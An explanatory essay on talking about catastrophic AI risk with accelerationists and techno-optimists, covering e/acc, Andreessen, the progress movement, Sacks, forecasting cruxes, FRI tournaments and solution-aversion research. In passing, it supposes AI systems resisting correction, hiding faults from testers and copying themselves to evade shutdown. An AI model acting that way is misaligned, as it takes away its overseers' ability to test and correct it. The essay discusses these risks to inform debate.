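# Discussing catastrophic AI risk with accelerationists and techno-optimists

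## Who favours rapid AI development, and why

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. It could result from misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pathogen, or from the system's own actions. Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot be sure what aims a system has acquired. A capable enough system might pursue the wrong aims and resist correction. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody can measure the probability, and specialists' estimates range from almost zero to more than half.

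Many people know all this and still want AI to arrive sooner. Accelerationists think that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that most attempts to slow it do harm. Techno-optimists think that technology is the main source of human progress and that more technology is the best remedy for the problems it causes, though many accept some safety rules. The labels overlap, and it is hard to infer a person's reasons from either. A White House adviser who wants to stay ahead of China and an online writer who looks forward to machine successors will both oppose a pause, but a useful conversation about risk would be quite different with each.

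### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose central belief is that AI development should speed up. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it to applause, criticism and bafflement. The name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which many early AI safety advocates belonged. Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding Extropic, a startup that builds thermal computing hardware. Verdon intended e/acc to counter the "doomer" and degrowth movements.

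The movement's theory appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published that July. It starts from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result in statistical physics. The theorem states that the probability of a process, divided by the probability of the same process running backwards, equals e raised to the entropy produced (in units of Boltzmann's constant). A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore exponentially unlikely to run in reverse. The physicist Jeremy England used this to suggest how matter with a steady supply of energy might arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it, and so how life might begin. *Notes* goes much further. It claims that the universe favours whatever captures more free energy, that evolution is a special case of that tendency, and that intelligence is a faster version of evolution.

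The next step in the argument is that companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of them is most useful. This step relies on Fisher's fundamental theorem, from biology, which holds that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. On this view, a hundred firms trying a hundred approaches will adapt faster than a hundred firms following one rulebook, so regulation slows adaptation by reducing variance. Regulators, on the same view, also work from simple models of a chaotic system, and a corrupt or mistaken official at the top spreads the error everywhere below. The conclusion is that society should let markets discover what a new technology is good for.

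The physics does not establish the conclusion. The Crooks theorem compares a process with its own reversal; by itself it does not rank two different futures or show which is desirable. A commenter beneath the post illustrated this with a doctor who leaves a patient's cancer untreated because her nutrients will serve the ecosystem. The argument about markets does not depend on the physics. It is close to Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner can gather it. Many people who have never heard of dissipative adaptation accept the market argument, and it is the half worth discussing with most sympathisers.

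### Investors and founders

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the two best-known statements of the investors' case. He has a financial stake in AI. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his fund backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. That stake is a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them. He also accuses the other side of having a financial motive, writing that its researchers "are paid to be doomers".

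Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, deepen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. Evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, he argues, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no wants. He also complains that believers can't say what observation would prove the fear wrong. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated the text, pointed out that Andreessen promises infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutors before insisting that AI is only code, though Jacobs also saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. Andreessen was writing before companies routinely set AI agents to work on long tasks unsupervised, so it is better to ask someone who cites the essay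 whether they still think AI has no goals than to assume they do.

In his June 2023 essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Marc Andreessen concedes that AI will "no question" make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes enforcing existing law, since building a bioweapon is already a crime, and using AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. The second proposal resembles d/acc, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first.

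Four months later, Andreessen (2023) published a more strident text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for what it calls a six-decade campaign against technology. Anyone who opens with those terms may immediately lose readers who agree with the manifesto. But its list of enemies also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (established firms shaping rules to keep out competitors), which many safety advocates dislike too.

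The firm's politics since then have centred on startups. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the chief threat to small technology companies. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 conversation with Navin Girishankar, Andreessen still argued that many of the largest barriers to progress are institutional: regulation, policy choices and infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted the conversation and introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

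### The progress movement

The progress movement is quieter than the investors and shares their enthusiasm, but it does not list enemies. It grew up around a 2019 article in The Atlantic in which the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new science of progress. Its members want to know why growth and discovery speed up or stall, and spend much of their time on practical obstacles such as building permits, slow clinical trials and the way governments fund research.

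Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls his outlook solutionism. He believes that problems are real, including those that technology creates, and that people can solve them if they try. He counts safety among the achievements of progress, as with clean water, fire codes and aviation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, develops policy proposals from a similar outlook. Its AI work has covered ways to build power supplies for data centres faster and research to make AI systems secure. People in this movement disagree about how large the catastrophic risk is, but they are used to weighing costs against benefits, so a specific proposal with a stated cost suits them better than a general warning.

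### Officials who want national dominance

David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now leads the President's science council. He worries most about the race with China. In June 2026, he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

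Sacks supports some safety measures, as his statements of September 2026 show. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower development. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow themselves down. He objected to the antitrust waiver they also wanted, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and to an approval process that would displace product liability. A day later, in a Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) relayed in Chinese, he called making one's products safe a basic obligation. He also said that the United States should set some transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were independent of the AI companies. Even so, he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026),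 "I think this is becoming a panic."

President Trump's position is less clear. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the same remarks he accepted that guardrails were possible and blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. The next day he denied playing down the danger and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). An official who has to work with this White House can defend an audit standard by quoting Sacks, but cannot defend a coordinated slowdown that way.

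### People who are simply positive about technology

Far more people belong to no movement. They have used a chatbot to make sense of a diagnosis or fix a spreadsheet, they remember that earlier inventions made life easier, and they expect AI to do the same. Their experience has made them techno-optimists, though few would recognise the term. Liking the tools does not commit them to a view on how fast companies should build the next frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time), and many have never had a reason to form one. Experiments on how to talk about AI risk have mostly recruited from the general public, so their results apply to this group far better than to committed accelerationists, whom almost no study has tested directly.

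| Audience | What it values | What it fears | What it already accepts about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Growth of intelligence and civilisation; free experiment | Central control; stagnation | Very little in the way of rules; its founders trust competition to correct errors |
| Investors and founders | New companies; abundance; human mastery of machines | Regulatory capture; cartels; Chinese dominance | Misuse is a real danger; police should enforce existing law, and defenders should use AI |
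| Progress movement | Growth, science and institutions that can build | Stagnation; agencies that count only the risks of acting | Safety is an achievement of progress and worth research and money |
| Officials who want national dominance | An American lead in AI | Losing the lead to China; approval regimes | Companies must make safe products; Sacks also accepts liability, transparency and independent audits |
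| People positive about technology | Useful tools; better medicine; convenience | Losing those benefits for no good reason | Usually the sort of checks they know from cars and medicines |

### Serving people or replacing them

The most important division among supporters of rapid AI development is over whether human extinction counts as an objection to it. The e/acc *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and predict that consciousness will move into machines in order to spread beyond the solar system. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth, and argue that no higher species would exist if its ancestors had feared evolutionary forks. Someone who believes this can accept every step of an argument that AI will displace humanity and still consider the outcome good.

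The authors dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning capable machines with no inner experience, because they expect conscious systems to outcompete those without consciousness. So they do care whether our successors are conscious, but they offer no evidence for their claim about competition. Someone who holds their view might reasonably want to know more about this before humans hand over to AI.

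Only a minority holds this view, and the text itself attributes post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc". Andreessen professes accelerationism and names Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among the manifesto's "patron saints", but he wants a human population of 50 billion or more, calls technology and markets together perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, and insists that "all the machines work for us". Sacks and Trump talk about American advantage, which assumes that there will still be Americans to benefit. These audiences share the goal of human survival and control, and the disagreement is over whether AI threatens them and whether the proposed remedy would help. Accusing such a person of wanting humanity replaced is false and likely to end the conversation quickly.

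### The case for speed

Many accelerationists put the moral argument first. People are dying now of diseases that better science could cure, and in car crashes that better machines could prevent. If AI would bring those cures forward, delaying AI by a year delays them too, and the deaths in the meantime matter as much as deaths in an accident. Andreessen's manifesto calls such deaths "a form of murder". They are less visible politically, because an official who approves a harmful product will face an inquiry, while one who holds back a useful product never meets the patients it would have saved. The public bears nearly all of the loss, since inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Andreessen cites.

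Restrictions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. The agency that runs a restriction, the lawyers who interpret it and the large firms that have already paid to comply all have reason to defend it after the danger has passed or proved imaginary. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand American reactors by 2000; the country has fewer than a hundred today, and it burned coal and gas for decades when it might have had clean electricity instead. Andreessen also concluded from his experience of social media that restrictions spread. He accepts that some content must be off limits, but argues that once a system for restricting the worst of it exists, governments and pressure groups will keep demanding more. Temporary restrictions on AI, written in haste for models that will be obsolete in a year, could become permanent in the same way.

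The fear of concentrated power builds on an old observation about Prohibition, that sincere "Baptists" campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers made fortunes from the ban. Andreessen argues that honest worry about AI similarly gives cover to large companies that want licences their smaller rivals cannot afford. He points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians promoted as a fix for banks that were too big to fail but which left those banks larger. He thinks more than market share is at stake with AI, because he expects it to become the control layer for everything, giving whoever decides what it may say and do power over everyone who depends on it. The suspicion extends to the state. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), the interviewer recalled that Horowitz and Andreessen had left a White House meeting, late in the previous administration, dismayed at talk of classifying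 AI research as governments had reportedly once classified parts of physics. On this argument, enforcing a worldwide limit would be worse still, because AI is mathematics and code, and stopping it everywhere would require someone to watch every powerful computer on earth. Such a limit would bring certain tyranny to rule out an uncertain catastrophe.

Competition from other countries makes restraint look futile as well as harmful, because if one country stops, another will develop the same technology a little later. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that China's government sees AI as a means of authoritarian control over its population and intends to export that model, and he called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. If Sacks's estimate of the American lead is right, a nine-month pause would eliminate it. The leading country can set technical standards, sell its systems worldwide and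 insist on its own safety practices, whereas one that has fallen behind can only ask others to be careful. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously may also favour staying ahead, preferring that the first very powerful systems be built in a country where the government answers to voters and the press can report on accidents.

Failed warnings about earlier technologies give a reason to doubt the present warnings about AI. People have predicted ruin from electric light, cars, radio and the internet. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in the following decade, but farmers with better seeds proved him wrong. Commentators foresaw mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019, Andreessen notes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. That same year, OpenAI held back the full version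 of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it some months later without disaster. Andreessen concedes that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear, and that many new technologies have done real harm. But because so many confident predictions have failed, he places the burden of proof on the people making the next one. He expects them to say what would show that they are mistaken before they ask everyone else to give up the benefits.

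## Finding out what the disagreement is about

Andreessen asks pessimists what would prove them wrong, which is a fair question to ask him too. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and many of the questions people argue about most are not cruxes for anyone. Two people can spend an evening arguing about whether chatbots really understand language without changing their opinions about AI law, because those opinions never depended on the answer. It saves time to find out first what the other person expects to happen, and what would make them support a rule they now oppose.

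### Five questions to ask

The best question to start with is how capable AI will become, and how soon. Someone who expects a useful tool that spreads over decades, as electricity did, will usually think that existing law is adequate and that special rules for frontier models would be a burden with no benefit. Someone who expects AI to outdo human experts at nearly everything within five years has reason to want tests, tight security and some way to slow down. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts a person who thinks human labour will soon be obsolete with one who thinks AI might add half a percent to economic growth, and each will find the other's proposals bewildering.

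The next question is how hard it will be to keep such systems under human control. A person who thinks engineers will find and fix faults as they appear, as they did with aircraft, will favour releasing products and learning from their failures. That method fails if a system can hide its faults from its testers, or if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct the system. People who expect either problem want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and some want a halt until somebody knows how to show that.

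Someone can accept all of this and still oppose every bill, so the third question is whether government action would help. People who expect agencies to write obsolete rules that suit the largest companies tend to prefer liability, private auditors or defensive technology. People with more faith in agencies will consider licences and mandatory tests. An accelerationist who would never accept a new federal agency may not object to courts or insurers, so it helps to ask which institutions they trust.

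People may also disagree about whether rivals can coordinate. If no company or country will hold back, one that stops only loses its place, and the sensible policy is to stay ahead and guard the technology. If rivals can make an agreement and check that others keep it, joint limits become worth discussing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), quotes two people who disagree about this. The economist Samuel Hammond thinks the American companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that they are in one. If continuing is dangerous enough to the lab that does it, that lab does better to stop even if no other lab does, and its stopping makes it easier for the next lab to stop. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the systems are,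 so people who argue about coordination may actually disagree about whether the systems can be controlled.

The last question is what outcome the person wants. A few accelerationists would welcome machine successors. People who wouldn't may still rank their fears differently. Someone who fears a world government more than an uncontrolled AI could agree on every fact with someone who fears the AI more, and still choose different policies.

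Two people can also reject the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from 2023, uses that year's Munk Debate as an example. AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell both argued that AI posed no existential threat. LeCun regarded the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become so dangerous in the near term. Evidence of rapid progress might have changed Mitchell's mind, but LeCun could have accepted that evidence without changing his conclusion.

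### How much depends on the forecast

In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. He sorts people by how many "pills" they have taken. Someone who has taken the AI pill recognises what existing systems can do. Someone who has taken the AGI (artificial general intelligence) pill also expects AI to do most digital work soon, but thinks daily life will remain recognisable. Someone who has taken the ASI (artificial superintelligence) pill believes that, within our lifetimes, AI will do almost everything better than any human.

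Each pill supports a different set of policies. Mowshowitz thinks the AGI pill is enough reason to support precautions with few drawbacks, such as safety testing, audits and more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks only the ASI pill justifies measures with serious drawbacks, and some who have taken it want an international pause. His disagreement with the policy analyst Dean Ball fits this pattern. Ball thinks that things will probably go extremely well if society exercises "moderate prudence". Mowshowitz thinks this would probably not be enough, because he expects far more powerful systems than Ball does.

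The claim is much weaker for people who share a forecast. Mowshowitz describes the frontier labs as ASI-pilled, meaning that they expect superintelligence, yet they are building the technology he fears. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, identifies a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to race. An e/acc supporter may make the same forecast and look forward to it. Even people who are alarmed choose different remedies. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms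 until they could protect their models from theft. Irving wants people at frontier labs to stop capabilities research now, and Mowshowitz was not yet ready to agree.

People with different forecasts can also want similar things. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and was surprised by how much they agreed. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029; Erdil put it at 10 to 20%. Both thought either number was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause. Another important crux was whether AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them well, and whether the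 apparent niceness of today's models is evidence that they would.

Mowshowitz concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people also disagree about how dangerous a given capability is, which interventions are possible and how to balance values. He still thinks most people who ignore one half of a trade-off do so because of their forecast. That seems right about people who expect AI to stay roughly as it is, but wrong about many who expect superintelligence. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on runaway self-improvement. So capability is the right place to start, but if the forecasts match, the disagreement is about something further down the list.

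His vocabulary of pills is a poor choice for talking to the people he describes, since few like hearing that they haven't taken them. But he usefully asks those who expect AI to level off before superintelligence to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never be able to do, and what they could observe in the near future that would change their minds.

### Two opposed forecasts and a joint essay

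In April 2025 two teams published widely read and nearly opposite accounts of the future. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That September their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explained why a middle ground was hard to find. Two months later Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) joined the AI 2027 team to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk.

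The essay grew out of a two-day workshop at which Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. It lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams think AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Both accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems and that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. They also share several policy proposals, including independent audits.

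Their remaining disagreement is about what happens later. When they wrote, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on slow feedback from the real world. They also put more trust in ways of controlling AI that don't require solving alignment, while the *AI 2027* authors expect these to fail against superhuman systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor on both points at greater length.

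Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade. They are not accelerationists, but many techno-optimists have a similar view of AI as a useful and fairly ordinary technology. You could ask someone who holds this view what would count against it. They may also already accept several precautions without having changed their forecasts.

Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. In the Asterisk essay, all five authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, at least, they were proved wrong in less than a year.

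### Eight weeks of structured argument

A good conversation may not be enough to settle the disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records of prediction, discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

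Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested that suspicion in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller and more intensive project run in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants wrote on a shared forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. Most calls had a moderator, and each participant had to summarise the other's view.

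The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the risk. By the end, each group could state most of the other's best arguments much as the other would have, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

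Both groups also gave high odds that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Mowshowitz could fairly call this a dispute about superintelligence, but the sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, expected people to solve problems of control, and distrusted long theoretical arguments, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive.

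The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best 33. Some popular topics proved useless as cruxes. The median person in either group would not have changed their estimate on learning that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year to 2030, or that the government had begun to require tests before AI systems were deployed. The most useful shared question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Mostly, different events would change each group's estimates. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's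 estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters changed their minds, and about new technologies capable of causing extinction.

None of these people were accelerationists. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. FRI also paid its participants and picked them partly for being collaborative, so conditions for persuasion were unusually good. An hour's conversation with a committed opponent is unlikely to be more persuasive. The study is weaker evidence about people who have never thought about the subject, whose opinions may be easier to change.

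A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis. Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried one reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

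The 2022 superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in capability, but it doesn't show who is right about catastrophe, because a person can be wrong about the speed of progress and right that people will keep control.

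### A worked example

Suppose Ana wants AI development to slow down and Ben is an accelerationist. Each would support mandatory independent testing if they thought the risk of an AI catastrophe this century was above 5%. They consider the possibility that, by the end of 2028, an independent evaluator will report that a frontier model can copy itself to outside computers, pay for its own upkeep and evade shutdown. The numbers are invented.

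| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Overall risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ana multiplies 22% by 0.6 and 17% by 0.4, then adds the results to get 20%. Ben multiplies 11% by 0.1 and 1% by 0.9, and gets 2%.

The event is a crux for Ben because it would raise his estimate from 2% to 11%, past the point at which he would support testing. Ana would support testing either way, so it is not a crux for her. To change her conclusion, Ben needs a different question, perhaps whether researchers have found an approach to alignment that most careful critics accept. The median concerned participant in the FRI study said such an approach would lower their estimate to 2%.

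Waiting to see whether the event happens would narrow their disagreement either way, from 18 points to 11 if it does and 16 if it doesn't, because they also disagree about how likely it is. Ben thinks it unlikely, so he expects to learn little. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability, and used "red flags" to mean events that would greatly alarm someone who hardly expected them. Their median sceptic would have raised an estimate of 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, but put the chance of that by 2030 at roughly 0.2%.

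The arithmetic can also reveal that someone's estimates are inconsistent. If Ben had said that the event was 10% likely and would raise his estimate to 50%, his overall estimate would have to be at least 5%, not 2%. Working out which number to change might teach him more than another argument from Ana.

A conditional question about an AI law can be heard as asking how dangerous the world would be if the law had passed, or what effect the law would have. Someone might expect more danger in a world where Congress has passed the law, because only a frightening accident would have persuaded Congress to act, and still think the law itself would help. It helps to ask which question they are answering. A single percentage can also hide how little a person knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three more. Someone asked for the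 chance of rolling a star could say one in six or four in six, depending on whether they counted only the known star or all the possible ones. If Ben says 2% because he has no idea but thinks the risk sounds far-fetched, a reason to find it less far-fetched will help him more than a table.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Early that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He attributed the change to three months of debating the question and watching what AI could do.

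Part of his evidence came from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Progress in mathematics affected Patel more. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2025 they had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. About a month before he wrote, an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking profound questions or founding new fields, but thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why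 a result is true, while AI companies mostly want a training method that works, and persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, may be enough to find one.

Erdil is not convinced that faster research would compound into an explosion if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered another objector, who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of an explosion. Patel replied that he had long argued that models are held back in ordinary jobs because they learn poorly, and that it was naive to expect them to have automated all office work already.

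Mathematics was also a crux for almost none of FRI's participants. The median sceptic in 2023 gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and said that success would leave their estimate of catastrophe at about 0.1%. This need not conflict with Patel's reaction, because he was revising a date, not the probability of catastrophe. An accelerationist may accept his whole argument and be delighted by it. A useful next question is why they expect people to remain in control of such systems.

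It is easier to agree on what to watch for when the other person doubts how soon advanced AI will arrive. At the end of their debate, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. But Erdil also made predictions that anyone could check a year later. He expected that AI would by then be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

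## Choosing what to ask for

Someone can accept a forecast of very powerful AI and still refuse to believe in the danger because they know what request usually follows. In *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared doubts about climate science to medicine, where whether people believe a diagnosis often depends on the treatment. Psychologists call this solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. If it applies to AI, listeners may be less receptive to the same evidence when an advocate opens by asking for a pause than when the advocate asks for something they find acceptable.

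### How the remedy affects belief in the problem

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) investigated why Republicans doubted climate science more than Democrats did. In their first study, a survey, people who expected climate policy to damage the economy were also more sceptical of the science. A survey can't show which attitude came first, so Campbell and Kay also ran experiments. In one, all participants read the same scientific statement about how much the world would warm this century. Some then read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation expected at least as much warming as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the market remedy. The remedy made no difference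 to Democrats' responses.

People on the left reacted similarly in the last of the four studies, on violent break-ins. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control thought break-ins were less common. A safety advocate who dislikes deregulation might check whether they are too quick to dismiss evidence about the harms of delay.

Researchers at Texas Tech University and the University at Buffalo repeated the test in September 2020 for *Not My Pandemic* (2021). They showed 438 Americans, split almost evenly between the parties, a one-minute video about COVID-19 that stressed either strict government policy or market competition. Both videos ended with the same expert projections of American deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case. Conservatives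 gave higher estimates after the market video, but only for the case in which people followed the guidelines. When the researchers sorted participants by support for free markets instead of ideology, the effect appeared only for the case in which people didn't follow them. These results, from a sample recruited online, partly support the theory.

A technical remedy may also make a problem easier to accept. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants who read about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) were less divided along cultural lines over whether climate science was valid. An earlier version of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012), reported that these readers were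 also slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group, so the prospect of a technical fix had not made them complacent. *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015) objected that the text participants read gave an unrealistic picture of geoengineering. An advocate who oversells an appealing remedy for AI risk would face the same objection once the listener looked into it.

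The evidence has other weaknesses. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy in both parties, but they could not tell which caused the other. *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?* (Rode and Ditto, 2021) reviewed the experiments on wording and found some large effects. For example, calling a charge a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax" eliminated the partisan gap in support for it. But few of the experimenters measured what participants did afterward. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would end the political division.

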